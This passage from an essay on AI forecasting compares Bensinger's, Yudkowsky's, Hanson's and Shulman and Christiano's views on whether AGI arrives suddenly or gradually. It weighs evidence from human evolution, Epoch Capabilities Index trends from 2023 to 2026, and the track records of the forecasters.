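The dispute resumed in a long online discussion in 2021. Bensinger, who pictured AGI as a version of AlphaGo that acts on the physical world instead of a Go board, argued that general intelligence is something people will invent at a particular time. Every invention involves a jump from not having it to having it, he said, but most inventions don't matter enough for the jump to change the world. Unlike Microsoft Word, he argued, AGI would matter enough, partly because its makers could immediately run more copies on more computers.

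Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, also expected very fast progress near the end, driven by AI systems helping to build better AI and better chips, and by a huge increase in spending. He objected to the further assumption that somebody would find an algorithm far better than anything before it just as this acceleration began, calling it a "separate, additional miracle".

Suppose such an algorithm has a 2% chance of turning up in any year, and the period of rapid acceleration lasts five years. If the two are unrelated, the chance that the algorithm arrives during that period is only about 10%. Bensinger answered that they are related, because an AI that could reason about the world in general could do AI research, as people can, so inventing it would start the acceleration.

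That answer works only if the acceleration starts after AGI arrives, and it may already have started. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. More use doesn't guarantee better research, but developers are clearly using systems short of AGI to build those systems' successors. Shulman expected this order of events.

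Shulman also cited the history of technology, where very large single improvements are rare, including in computer science. Bensinger couldn't see why the history of bridges and steamships should be much evidence about AI. Ajeya Cotra, another participant, explained that the comparison was about how often somebody finds a trick that greatly improves something many people are already trying hard to improve. The first powered flight was a sudden advance in flying, but it didn't suddenly make travel cheaper, which a large industry was trying to do.

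Bensinger's argument is weak here because an invention can be discrete and still be nearly useless in its first version. He agreed that the quality of the first version depends on the technology, so calling general intelligence an invention doesn't show that it will arrive in a powerful form. The first version might be slow, expensive and worse than a competent person at most jobs.

### Chimpanzees and people

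Humans are the only known species that does science, so both sides looked at how humans came to do it. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms, and that these made people far more general. Bensinger agrees that human brains are not just larger chimpanzee brains. Evolution never selected people for particle physics or pharmacology, yet they acquired these abilities together, almost at once on a geological timescale.

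Another participant asked why we shouldn't think of a chimpanzee brain as a "baby" human brain. GPT-3 was a larger version of GPT-2 with much more general abilities. Perhaps something similar happened in evolution. Shulman didn't think the history of brains gave strong evidence of a fundamental new algorithm. Larger brains, along with gradually stronger selection for thinking, communication and culture, might explain the change.

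Hanson's explanation was culture. Once people gained the ability to pass on knowledge, which could happen only once, each generation could start from what the last had learned. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Peter McCluskey cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* in support. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most types of intelligence test and better only at learning from others. Adults outperform chimpanzees on many types, but not all. McCluskey asked why, if people have much better general intelligence, it is hard to see at age three.

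One possible answer is that children develop slowly, so a three-year-old's brain is further from its adult state than a chimpanzee's. But the finding still weakens the idea that a better algorithm explains nearly everything.

If a new algorithm made humans more capable than chimpanzees, AI could make a similar leap when researchers find one. If brain size did, AI should improve as networks grow, though it might still cross a threshold. If culture did, a system that can read could get most of the benefit from existing text, which is roughly what language models do. The biological evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Bensinger also doubted that the question was decisive, because even if human brains were scaled-up chimpanzee brains, it wouldn't follow that chimpanzee brains were scaled-up versions of something like GPT-3.

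### What the four positions predicted

Many of these writers' predictions are about a time that has not come yet, so it helps to separate the period before AGI from its arrival.

| | Before AGI | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky** | A few important ideas drive progress, with occasional sharp accelerations | One system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world |
| **Bensinger** | Useful systems, but none that reason about the physical world in general | A leap in ability, with the sciences arriving more or less together |
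| **Hanson** | Sudden gains in single products; broad ability needs many tools and much human knowledge | Growth across the whole economy, with no one far ahead |
| **Shulman and Christiano** | Weaker general systems come first, and jumps shrink as the field grows | Very fast progress, but without one enormous leap |

### The Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to 2026

The best available record of general progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by about 6 points a year. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length.

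In between, seventeen models set a new record. The two largest gains came from the first reasoning models, 6.6 points for o1-mini in September 2024 and 6.0 for o1 that December. None of the other fifteen models raised the record by more than 3.2 points. At the old rate of progress, the two large gains together would have taken about two years, but they came within about three months of each other. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact sizes of the gains don't mean much, but progress did speed up.

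After that, the record score rose at a nearly constant rate. A straight line through the records from September 2024 to June 2026 gives 165.3 for early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out and scored 166.

On ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored about eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol had two months before. On the index, Astra is only four points ahead of Sol. Both results can be right, because a small general improvement can produce a large change on one test. Epoch AI models the link between the index and each benchmark with an S-shaped curve:

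expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is a model's score on the index, m is the index score at which a model gets half marks on the test, and k is the steepness of the curve. On an invented steep test with m = 160 and k = 1, a model that goes from 158 to 162 on the index improves from 12% to 88%. On an invented shallow test with the same m and k = 0.2, it improves only from 40% to 60%. At the recent rate, models gain four points in about three and a half months, so someone who watched only the steep test would think that AI had suddenly learned a new skill.

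Even a gain spread over a year can look dramatic on a single test. Leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This supports Hanson's warning against drawing large conclusions from one narrow success, a warning that applies to ARC-AGI-3 as much as to Go.

A jump in general intelligence should raise scores on many tests together, and the index would make that easier to see because it combines many tests. It would, however, hide a jump on only one of them.

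A better reason for caution is that the distances between scores on the index depend on its makers' assumptions, as they do on an IQ scale. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of improvement as one from 150 to 160, so the straightness of the line depends partly on those assumptions. Another reason is that developers train their models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the 2024 acceleration on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to write working code without any tools. Developers have focused less on that set-up in recent training, though there was also little earlier data to compare with.

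The record also starts just after what may have been the largest step. GPT-4 scored 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which belonged to OpenAI's previous generation of models. A gain of that size would take about two years at the rate that followed. Scores from this period are especially uncertain, but a graph that starts at GPT-4 will look smoother than one that starts a year earlier.

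### Which predictions have done badly

Hanson's doubts about simple, general designs have held up poorly. Language models use essentially one design for translation, programming, law and mathematics, where he expected many specialised tools. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that GPT-2 and GPT-3 repeated the pattern of AlphaGo Zero. A simple network with a lot of computing power beat more specialised programs, and a larger version did much better a year later. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that benchmark scores correlate well even across domains. Language models have not yet reached AGI, so Hanson could still be right that the remaining abilities need many more tools, but his estimate of centuries looks very hard to defend.

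Yudkowsky's predictions about computing power have held up badly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, cites his estimate that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer. But the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and the review considers this growth essential to most of the progress in AI. The review gives Hanson a slight advantage overall. However, Hanson had thought highly of Cyc, a project to build AI by entering facts about the world by hand, and Yudkowsky was right to expect little of it.

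AlphaGo Zero was also a poor guide to the value of human knowledge. Language models depend on a large share of everything people have written. According to the review, the paper on Google's PaLM 2 model lists more people for work on the model's data than for work on its design. AI may later outgrow human knowledge in every field, as it did in Go, but so far the broadest systems are those trained on the most of it.

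No single laboratory has pulled far ahead, either. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. Kokotajlo judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals. This fits Christiano's expectation that leads will shrink as more people compete. This evidence counts against using AlphaGo Zero as a model for the AI industry today, but not against one company gaining a much larger lead later if its AI starts to improve itself.

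The acceleration in 2024 is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view. He said in 2021 that he expected trends to break upward occasionally, when someone introduced a new idea as important as the transformer. Training models to reason may have been such an idea. Christiano said in the same discussion that he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling computing power, and that he would be more surprised as the field grew. He conceded that the transformer had done much better than that in translation. The index can't show whether reasoning models did too, because it doesn't compare systems trained with equal amounts of computing power.

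Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed whether a machine might prove the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky thought that such a proof would fit his view better than Christiano's if it came before AI had made the world economy grow much faster. Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. The proof by Alpöge and Claude came without any such boom, but it favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because it wasn't fully automated and Christiano had said that an early proof wouldn't surprise him much.

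### Has the threshold already passed?

Language models have become more general gradually. GPT-3 could attempt many tasks but did most of them badly, and its successors did more of them better. GPT-5 scored about twice as high as GPT-4 on the test-based definition of AGI. This gradual improvement is what a world with "baby AGIs" would look like, and Bensinger denied in 2021 that we lived in such a world.

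Whether this counts against him depends on where he puts the threshold for reasoning about the world "at all". If today's models have crossed it, he was wrong, because they did so without the leap he expected. If they haven't, his main prediction is untested, because he never said that progress before the threshold would be uneven.

A forecaster who is unsure whether general intelligence will arrive suddenly or gradually can still learn a little from such a steady record. Suppose, using invented figures, that she gives the two equal chances and thinks this record had a 70% chance if the arrival will be sudden and a 90% chance if it will be gradual. Her probability for a sudden arrival should then fall from 50% to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.45), or about 44%. The steady record makes a sudden arrival somewhat less likely in this example, but doesn't rule it out.

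AlphaGo's history suggests that a sudden advance could come from a neglected approach. Its leap was possible because few people had worked seriously on neural networks for Go, since the early versions offered little reward. AI companies now compete hard to improve language models, so large leaps there are less likely. But if full AGI needs a different approach whose early versions earn no money, few companies may pursue it, and the one that succeeds could be far ahead. Ineffable Intelligence's plan to build AI that learns everything from experience fits this pattern a little, although with more than a billion dollars behind it, the plan is not neglected, and competitors would probably copy the approach soon after it showed results.
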